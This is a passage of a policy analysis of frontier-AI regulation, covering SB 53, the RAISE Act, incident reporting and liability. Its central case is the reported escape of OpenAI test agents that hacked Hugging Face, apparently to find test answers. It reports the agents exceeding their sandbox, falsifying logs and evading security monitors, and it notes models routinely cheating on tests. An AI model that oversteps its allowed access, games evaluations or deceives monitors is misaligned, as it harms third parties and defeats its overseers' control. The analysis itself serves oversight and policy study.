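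Gallagher's most important example is Anthropic, which supported SB 53. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of using its more detailed, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher argues that the compliance document is much thinner because it defines levels of risk without committing the company to particular safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the voluntary policy's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher is not a neutral judge, and Anthropic may have had a harmless reason for keeping two documents, such as wanting to revise its voluntary policy without legal risk. But if her description is right, the law left Anthropic's most specific promises unenforceable.

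Precise promises can also bias a developer's own judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the old version created enormous pressure to conclude that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. OpenAI faced the allegation that it broke its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex because it had rated the model High on uncertain evidence. If it had waited for proof, it would have been less cautious but also less exposed to the allegation. An Attorney General who pursued every such case might lead developers to choose lower ratings.

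A large developer also has some control over when it must report. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified model, but the developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first said its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later added that it had run further safety tests. Google may have been right that the update was safe, but the public could not check this from tests on an earlier version.

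The law does limit how vague a developer can be. The developer must address all ten subjects and must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A vague framework would also do little to help a company convince a jury that it had been careful. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53 is right not to prescribe standards, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know which are best. That is a good reason to keep particular tests out of the statute, but it does less to justify letting a company decide whether to commit to any test at all.

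If courts accept any plausible reading a developer offers of unclear wording in its framework, developers will have every reason to write loosely. If courts interpret ambiguity against the developer that wrote the framework, as they often do with contracts, loose wording becomes a risk. SB 53 doesn't specify which approach courts should take. It excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it contains no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

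The low maximum penalty makes the problem worse. A company with $20bn in annual revenue that expects a new model to add 5% would lose about $2.7 million in sales for each day of delay, more than twice the maximum penalty for one violation. The state might be able to count several violations, since SB 53 doesn't specify whether a breach that lasts a month counts once or 30 times. If it can't, the company has more to fear from bad publicity and lawsuits than from the penalty.

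### Who checks the plans

The strongest defence of SB 53 is that it was never meant to be California's final law on frontier AI. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for better laws. This is a many-try argument because it assumes legislators will have time to use what they learn. Some of the report's contributors also worked on the 2025 California report, and others have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but are not detached from it.

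Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government to verify the results. Americans for Responsible Innovation counters that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text supports this criticism, since it gives officials no routine access to a developer's tests or to the unredacted versions of published documents. The Attorney General can demand records, as he did from OpenAI, but he needs some reason to ask.

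Ziosi and colleagues think that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. They also say the state still has to choose how detailed frameworks should be. SB 53 doesn't authorise any agency to set that level of detail by regulation, so more detailed requirements would probably have to come from the legislature or the courts. In August 2026, OpenAI called for an amendment that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would go beyond disclosure, because it would apply to every developer, including those that hadn't promised to do such monitoring.

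### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Its maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

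Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version is much closer to SB 53, as it drops the bar on deployment and adopts California's revenue threshold of $500 million. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Hochul's announcement. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it has not yet had a test like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the Act with California's law and a newer Illinois law because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Illinois law also includes audits.

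New York's law differs from California's mainly by creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish yearly reports. The office will not license models, but it gives New York something like the specialist regulator that was cut from SB 1047 in August 2024. Its staff could ask a developer to clarify an unclear sentence in its framework before the next model comes out, which nobody in California's government has a clear duty to do. Developers will probably prefer to write one framework for every state, so their answers to New York could also make their promises in California more precise.

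## Incident reporting: what must be told, to whom and how soon

SB 53 requires developers to publish their plans and report certain incidents. But when OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test in July 2026, California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

### From a strange log entry to a changed rule

Reporting starts when someone notices an incident, such as an engineer who sees in the logs that a model has reached the internet from a test environment that should have confined it. The developer must then decide whether the event meets the law's trigger, which is the description of what a company has to report. The developer often has few facts at this stage and a commercial interest in the answer.

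California requires very little information in the report a developer sends when an event meets the trigger. According to the statute's text on the legal site Counsel Stack, the form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

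Officials then decide which reports need attention first. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review every report from a frontier developer and may review reports from members of the public, who can use the same online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

A report of a serious incident should lead to an investigation, since a few sentences written soon after the incident is discovered rarely explain its cause. The findings then have to reach others who could make the same mistake, including rival developers. Finally, a company changes its practice or a legislature changes the law.

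These later steps can work without any legal duty. After OpenAI published its account of the July attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs for anything similar. It found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations, because an outside company running the tests had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic stopped the tests and told the organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic described the search to California legislators on 10 August, according to CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anthropic might have found the cases much later, or never, if OpenAI had not published its account.

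### Near misses and why companies keep them quiet

On the many-try view, near misses are valuable because people can learn from them before anyone suffers, and there are probably many more of them than disasters. Suppose that one in 20 escapes from a test environment harms an outsider, and that developers have ten escapes in a year. There is about a 60% chance that none of the ten does any harm. In that case, a law that required reports only after harm would produce none that year, while a law that required a report of every escape would produce ten.

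Companies have several reasons not to volunteer these reports. The developer faces bad publicity and official questions, while much of the benefit goes to competitors who learn from its mistake. The report might also help a future plaintiff show that the developer had a warning. And because nothing terrible happened, busy staff can easily decide that the event wasn't important.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn against tying a reporting duty to a company's own risk assessments without setting minimum requirements for those assessments. A company could then avoid reporting by assessing its models less thoroughly. They also point out that, under a mostly voluntary system, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't.

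Nobody outside the companies knows how many near misses go unreported. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not show they had none. Meta disclosed one within weeks. Some companies do volunteer embarrassing facts. The day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused a different model after that model escaped from its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

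### Triggers, clocks and recipients

The main American and European rules differ in which events they cover, when the clock starts and who receives the report.

| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | An event that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm through a model's autonomous behaviour, theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use | 72 hours after the developer learns of the event or has facts that support a reasonable belief in it | California's Attorney General |
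| SB 53 | Any of four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same four kinds of incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | New York State, through its new office in the Department of Financial Services |
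| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened |
| EU Code of Practice (most capable general-purpose models) | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

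Article 73 applies to AI systems in sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with Article 55, replaces that phrase with fixed deadlines. Its signatories also promise to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days after that. These continuing reports suit an investigation that takes months much better than California's optional amendment does.

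A California State Assembly analysis lists four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53. The first is accessing, changing or stealing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, if this results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

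Only SB 53's deception category can apply before anyone has been harmed. This also makes the 24-hour rule less useful as an early warning, because the rule applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If a developer lost control of a model that was about to disable a hospital's equipment, but the model had not yet injured anyone or deceived the developer, SB 53 would not clearly require a report.

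Reporting deadlines can also start at different points. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, so a developer that takes three weeks to confirm a suspected incident could still meet the deadline. SB 1047's deadline would have run from when the developer had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery but doesn't specify how certain the developer must be for an incident to count as discovered.

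### Who knew what about the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

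OpenAI had already had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity by agents, and on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI described both events in a technical report on 26 August and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". They would have looked like near misses at the time, but they may not all have been harmless, since Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local.

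Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems, which ran from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July it published an account of the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, and by then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask about the effects of the breach, apparently unaware that its own agents had caused it.

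The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes what happened next in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating its agents' activity in its own systems. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found during the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face, the victim, had therefore found the attack first, and it learned who was behind it about ten days after it began.

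California learned about the attack from what the companies chose to publish. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been disclosed voluntarily rather than under a reporting duty.

### Did it meet SB 53's threshold?

At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had come through the state's portal. He did not answer directly. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, but he did not specify which threshold. Bauer-Kahan then mentioned 50 deaths or injuries and a billion dollars of damage. Those figures do not settle the question, because the deception category doesn't require any harm.

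The category for model weights doesn't apply, because nobody was killed or injured. Even if the agents had copied OpenAI's most valuable model onto a third party's server, SB 53 would have required a report under this category only if somebody had been killed or injured as a result.

The category for catastrophic harm doesn't apply either. The damage to Hugging Face was real, but nothing suggests that it approached $1 billion.

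The attack was clearly a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Late amendments to the bill added this condition, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Without it, this category would very probably have covered the attack.

That leaves deception, which Arnold and Llerena divide into three elements. In July they wrote that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Stronger evidence has since come from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI invited to study the incident. They found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports, and had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented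 the Hugging Face breach*.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought this element was arguably met, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether agents would deceive their developer. KQED interpreted the exception too broadly when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

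Their strongest doubt concerned the requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". They argued that an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries is far less serious than mass casualties, and that almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to raise the risk. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control or carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and these agents did both. The damage could be far greater if the next target were a power company. But the definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk of harm on a catastrophic scale, and a court might not infer that from a break-in at a software company.

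Snow's conclusion was therefore defensible but not certain, and the August findings on deception have weakened it. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien also write that the incident "likely falls below" state reporting thresholds. This uncertainty is a serious fault in the law. As Arnold and Llerena argue, officials need a report to find out whether an AI deceived its developer or revealed a greater danger, so it makes little sense to require the developer to establish these things before reporting.

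Even if SB 53 had applied, it might have added very little. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. The state would have received a short statement with less detail than OpenAI's blog post.

### Would SB 1047 or the EU's rules have caught it?

Wiener claimed that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he is probably right about the bill's reporting duty. The bill did not require deception or injury for an incident to be reportable. The agents behaved autonomously in a way that no user had requested, and the controls that should have confined them failed. The bill's exemption for evaluations did not apply to its reporting duty.

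OpenAI could still have argued that the incident did not "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm. The Attorney General would have had a good answer, since the company had just lost control of agents able to break into other companies' systems. But this dispute resembles the one over catastrophic risk under SB 53, so SB 1047 would not have removed all the doubt.

A shorter deadline might have helped most after the alert of 27 June. If that alert had given OpenAI reason to believe that a reportable incident had happened, its report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face. Under a 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. But staff who thought the test could continue would probably not have classified the alert as a reportable incident, in which case the shorter deadline would have made no difference.

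The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, so a report might have been due by 25 July. But as The Next Web points out, Article 55's duties apply once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the breach was mainly due to a research model it never released. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which gives the AI Office a better argument if OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe.

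### Telling the victim, and telling Australia

SB 53 requires no notice to the company or person whose systems a model has entered, and a report to a state office does not help a victim that does not know what has happened. Hugging Face had good enough security to catch the intrusion itself, but a small clinic or town council might not. If developers had to warn victims directly, victims could change passwords and check for stolen data while the developer was still investigating.

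Incidents also cross borders. Australia received delayed notice of access to a portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. SB 53 would have required a report only if the access had led to death or injury or if the deception category applied, and the report would have gone to California. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to the federal government, the legislature, the governor and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena suggest that American officials share information with close allies, and note that the EU AI Act already allows the European Commission to do so under confidentiality agreements. A victim abroad would be warned sooner if the developer had to notify it directly than if one government had to pass the warning to another.

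### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it publicly asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor unreleased models for attacks on third parties. According to Engadget, it also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal controls.

The proposal addresses a real weakness, because OpenAI took about a week after the attack began to find out what its agents had done. But it concerns monitoring, and a developer that detected an escape could still have no duty to report it. To close this gap, legislators would also need to change the definition of a critical safety incident. The proposal's focus on third parties might leave out an escape that threatened no other company, such as an agent that breaks only into its own developer's systems.

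In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports a more cynical explanation. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, said that costly monitoring rules could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that start-ups often could not absorb compliance costs. Applying the monitoring duty only to developers above SB 53's revenue threshold would remove much of this objection.

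Arnold and Llerena propose a broader requirement that companies report events likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. These could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would always have to be reported, even if they caused no harm. An agency would have limited power to refine the list as people learned more, a power no agency has under SB 53.

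### Secrecy, lawsuits and too many reports

Developers worry that a report will reveal trade secrets or teach attackers how to exploit a weakness. SB 53 therefore exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers may easily guess which company an incident involved. To prevent this, officials might remove so much detail that engineers could learn nothing useful.

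A better system would give different readers different reports, such as a full confidential account for officials, a technical warning for other developers, and a summary for the public once it was safe to publish one. Public discussion is also useful. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, raised many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack within days.

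The fear of lawsuits is harder to answer, because a lawyer might reasonably advise the next developer to write less than OpenAI did. OpenAI's report was unusually candid and included an admission about missed signals that any plaintiff would want to quote. Alabama had already subpoenaed the company that week, and California sued over the incident in November.

American pilots can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could stop plaintiffs from using a promptly filed near-miss report as evidence of negligence, but still let them sue over real harm and demand the underlying logs. It could not offer the same anonymity, because there are very few frontier developers compared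 with thousands of pilots.

Mandatory reporting also makes honesty less of a disadvantage. If every developer has to report escapes, the first to report one no longer looks uniquely careless. This works only if authorities occasionally catch and punish companies that conceal incidents. Otherwise, honest companies will still attract most of the scrutiny.

The last objection is that a wider trigger would send officials too many trivial reports. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and OpenAI's investigation covered billions of actions by its agents. If developers had to write a separate report every time a model tried to cheat, nobody would read most of them.

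A law can treat a cheating attempt differently from an escape. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for many less urgent events, and a brief initial notice for serious ones when a full report would distract staff from containing the problem. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask companies how often internal models acted outside their authorised boundaries in the past year. Legislators could require large developers to include that count in the summaries of internal-use risk they already send California, with a fuller account of any escape that reached the internet. This would add little work compared with running the tests.

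Even with more reports, regulators would need people who can understand them. Ziosi and colleagues identify triage as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Snow said his office was still writing procedures for responding to extreme AI incidents. The office also lacks a dedicated power to investigate a developer's systems, so it depends largely on what the developer provides.

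The outside review of the Hugging Face attack shows the limits of that arrangement. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only part of the relevant period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the dates as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives 26 June to 13 July. On either account, the review excluded the warning in late May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively the company responded. They learned much about the agents, but they could not tell the public whether OpenAI's managers had acted responsibly.

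### If the first serious incident is the last

Reporting after harm is useless if the harm leaves nobody able to respond. In the earlier illustration, one escape in 20 harms an outsider. If that harm were irrecoverable, a law that required reports only after harm would never produce a useful one. A law that required a report of every escape would produce 19 warnings on average before the disaster, but there would still be a one-in-20 chance that the first escape caused it.

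A faster deadline would not solve this. The agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until a week after it ended. California's 24-hour rule would have been too slow even if it had applied, and so would a proposed 48-hour deadline, because both start only after someone discovers the problem.

Near-miss reports could still help on the one-try view, but only if visible warning signs come before the decisive failure. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weak systems will apply to much stronger ones. A more capable model might also conceal its failed attempts. The agents in July put less effort into avoiding humans than into evading automated checks, and investigators could reconstruct much of what they had done. If a later model hid its actions better, a long period without reports would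 be poor evidence that the model was safe.

Someone also has to act on the warning, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to halt a test or suspend a model. OpenAI had that power on 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

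## Liability: making developers pay for harm

If a court found that OpenAI was careless to let its evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, the company could have to pay damages for the attack that followed, even though no official had the power to stop the test. A claimant in the United States can seek damages on several legal grounds, each requiring different proof.

### Negligence, defective products and dangerous activities

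In a negligence case, the claimant must show carelessness, causation and that an injury of that kind was foreseeable. Courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. In a case over the July attack, a claimant would point to the flaws in OpenAI's test environment and the warnings its staff received. OpenAI could reply that its competitors take similar risks. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written prompts to restrain them. Following common practice helps a defendant but isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to provide working radios, although few tug companies provided them at the time.

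Weil doubts that negligence liability is broad enough. He points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver should have chosen a lighter car. He expects judges to treat AI the same way. They would check that the developer used well-established safety methods, without asking whether anyone should have built such a model when researchers know so little about controlling it.

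Product liability makes a company pay for injuries that a defective product causes. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture, varying by state, of strict rules and rules much like negligence, despite its reputation for strictness. In many states, a claimant who says a design is defective has to show that the company could reasonably have chosen a safer one. She must also persuade the court that an AI model is a product. In 2024, software usually did not count as one unless it was part of a physical object.

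In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida took a broader view of what counts as a product. Megan Garcia had sued the chatbot company Character.ai after her 14-year-old son, who had talked extensively with its chatbots, died by suicide. The judge allowed the case to proceed, letting her treat the app as a product in her claims about its design but not in claims about the ideas it expressed. The ruling did not establish that the app was defective. It also offers little help to someone harmed by an unreleased model, because product liability generally covers things a company has sold or distributed.

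The law imposes strict liability, which applies even to people who were careful, for abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a town. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how dangerous, common and valuable it is, and how far reasonable care can reduce the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, because few companies do it and the harm could be unusually large. But they note that courts are reluctant to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities.

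A claimant may find it hard to argue both strict liability and negligence. If she shows that a properly sealed network would have prevented the July attack, she helps her negligence case but weakens her strict liability case, because she has shown that reasonable care can control the danger. Strict liability is easier to justify if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to make a very capable model safe. It also suits training and testing better than release, because courts usually decline to apply it to a dangerous object once the maker has sold it or given up control.

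### Public nuisance and consumer protection

State lawyers can bring two further claims without tracing a loss to each victim. One is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a road or river. In California, the state must show that the interference is substantial and that the harm outweighs the social value of the defendant's conduct. The usual remedy is abatement, which means removing the hazard or paying for its removal.

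Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. Under either court's reasoning, an unreleased model that breaks into computers is easier to treat as a nuisance than a legal painkiller is, because nobody bought the model and the victims had no dealings with its maker.

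Consumer-protection law is mainly about dishonest or unfair business. California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To prove deception, the state needs to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that a particular customer relied on them. A private claimant must also have lost money or property. A court can order the company to change its conduct and return money it obtained unfairly, and government lawyers can also ask for penalties. The statute doesn't provide for ordinary damages, so a victim who wants compensation for an injury needs another claim.

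### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's November suit against OpenAI relies on both nuisance and consumer law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such experiments under strict control, but broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped.

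Under the consumer law, the state argues that those assurances were misleading and that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. For the nuisance claim, it argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. By itself, a break-in that ended in July would be weak evidence of a continuing hazard, so the state also describes later discoveries, including an attack in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

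According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have done no harm outside the company. The number supports the claim that the danger is continuing, but it is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen in early July, unless many of the cases came before then.

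The state says it cannot judge the full extent of the problem because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions or goals. OpenAI also objects that the suit singles it out, which is a fair argument for a rule that covers the whole industry but would not excuse misleading statements.

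California is using OpenAI's warnings in its case against the company, noting that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". Public warnings like these make it easier for a claimant to show that the harm was foreseeable. Silence wouldn't fully protect a developer, because a court can also consider what other experts were saying, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer fewer public warnings.

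The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on what counts as a violation. At $2,500 per violation, counting each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two named OpenAI entities would bring a total of $400,000. If the court instead counted every misleading message that reached a customer, a million messages would bring a penalty of $2.5 billion per defendant. California has won large sums by counting this way. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

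The request for court-ordered safeguards may matter more than the money. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its test environments, have staff watch them, and halt a test when certain alerts appear. Although the lawsuit concerns a past incident, such an order would create an ex ante rule. OpenAI would have to meet the conditions before every new test, and a breach could put it in contempt of court even if nobody was harmed.

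Such a rule would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would have to write it in enough detail to enforce it, probably with expert help. It could also take years. A preliminary injunction would be faster, and public authorities can get one more easily in California courts. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a government body is likely to win under a statute that provides for injunctions, the court presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. OpenAI could rebut that presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave harm, for example by stopping its safety research along with its other work. No court has yet ruled on any part of the case.

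A second lawsuit would avoid the complaint about singling out one company. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer organisation Public Citizen and two others sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same consumer law in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They argue that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems. As private claimants, they first have to show that they lost money or property themselves. If they succeed on the main argument, it would be hard for the judge to order the companies to install adequate safeguards after finding that none exist. The logical remedy would be an order to stop, but few judges would impose that on an industry without a clear instruction from the legislature.

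### Causation, misuse and open models

A private victim usually has to prove that a particular developer's failure probably caused her injury, and this ordinary standard of proof can produce odd results. Suppose 100 similar criminals attempt the same kind of attack, and 10 would succeed without AI. With a developer's model, 15 succeed. The model accounts for a third of the successful attacks, but no victim can show that it probably made the difference in her case, so the developer pays nothing. Liability therefore does little about a model that gives modest help to many attackers. If 25 succeed instead, the chance that the model made the difference in any one case rises to 60%. Every victim can now win, and the developer pays for all 25 attacks although its model added only 15.

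The attacker's own choice to misuse a model is another obstacle to holding its developer liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts increasingly treat a third party's misuse as a barrier to liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Developers regularly warn about misuse, which should help victims show that it was foreseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be undesirable or hard to administer. Courts in different states could rule differently on AI.

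Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI in Florida over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in an early test of developer liability. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in November to dismiss the amended suits, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims. A ruling for OpenAI would not necessarily protect a developer whose model designed a computer worm, because a novice might be unable to write the worm without the model, whereas a gunman can plan a shooting without a chatbot.

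Open-weight release makes each of these problems worse. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may have logs of who asked for what. Someone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and use it without leaving any record with the developer. The developer will say that the user altered the product. The victim can reply that the alteration was predictable and that publishing the weights was careless, which shifts the focus of the case to the tests the developer ran before release. The victim may have nobody else worth suing, since the person who altered the model could be anonymous or poor.

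Full liability could also prevent open releases that do more good than harm. For example, a free model might bring the public $500 million in benefits and cause $100 million in expected harm. A developer that expects to earn only $50 million from releasing it won't do so if it has to pay for all the harm. A company selling the same model by subscription would be more willing to accept the liability because it could keep more of the benefit.

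Sometimes a victim knows that an AI model caused her loss but cannot tell whose model it was. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which involved women injured by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Those manufacturers had sold the same drug, but AI models differ in ability and in how well their safeguards work, so a careful developer could fairly object to paying for harm that a careless one caused.

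### What the chatbot suits have shown so far

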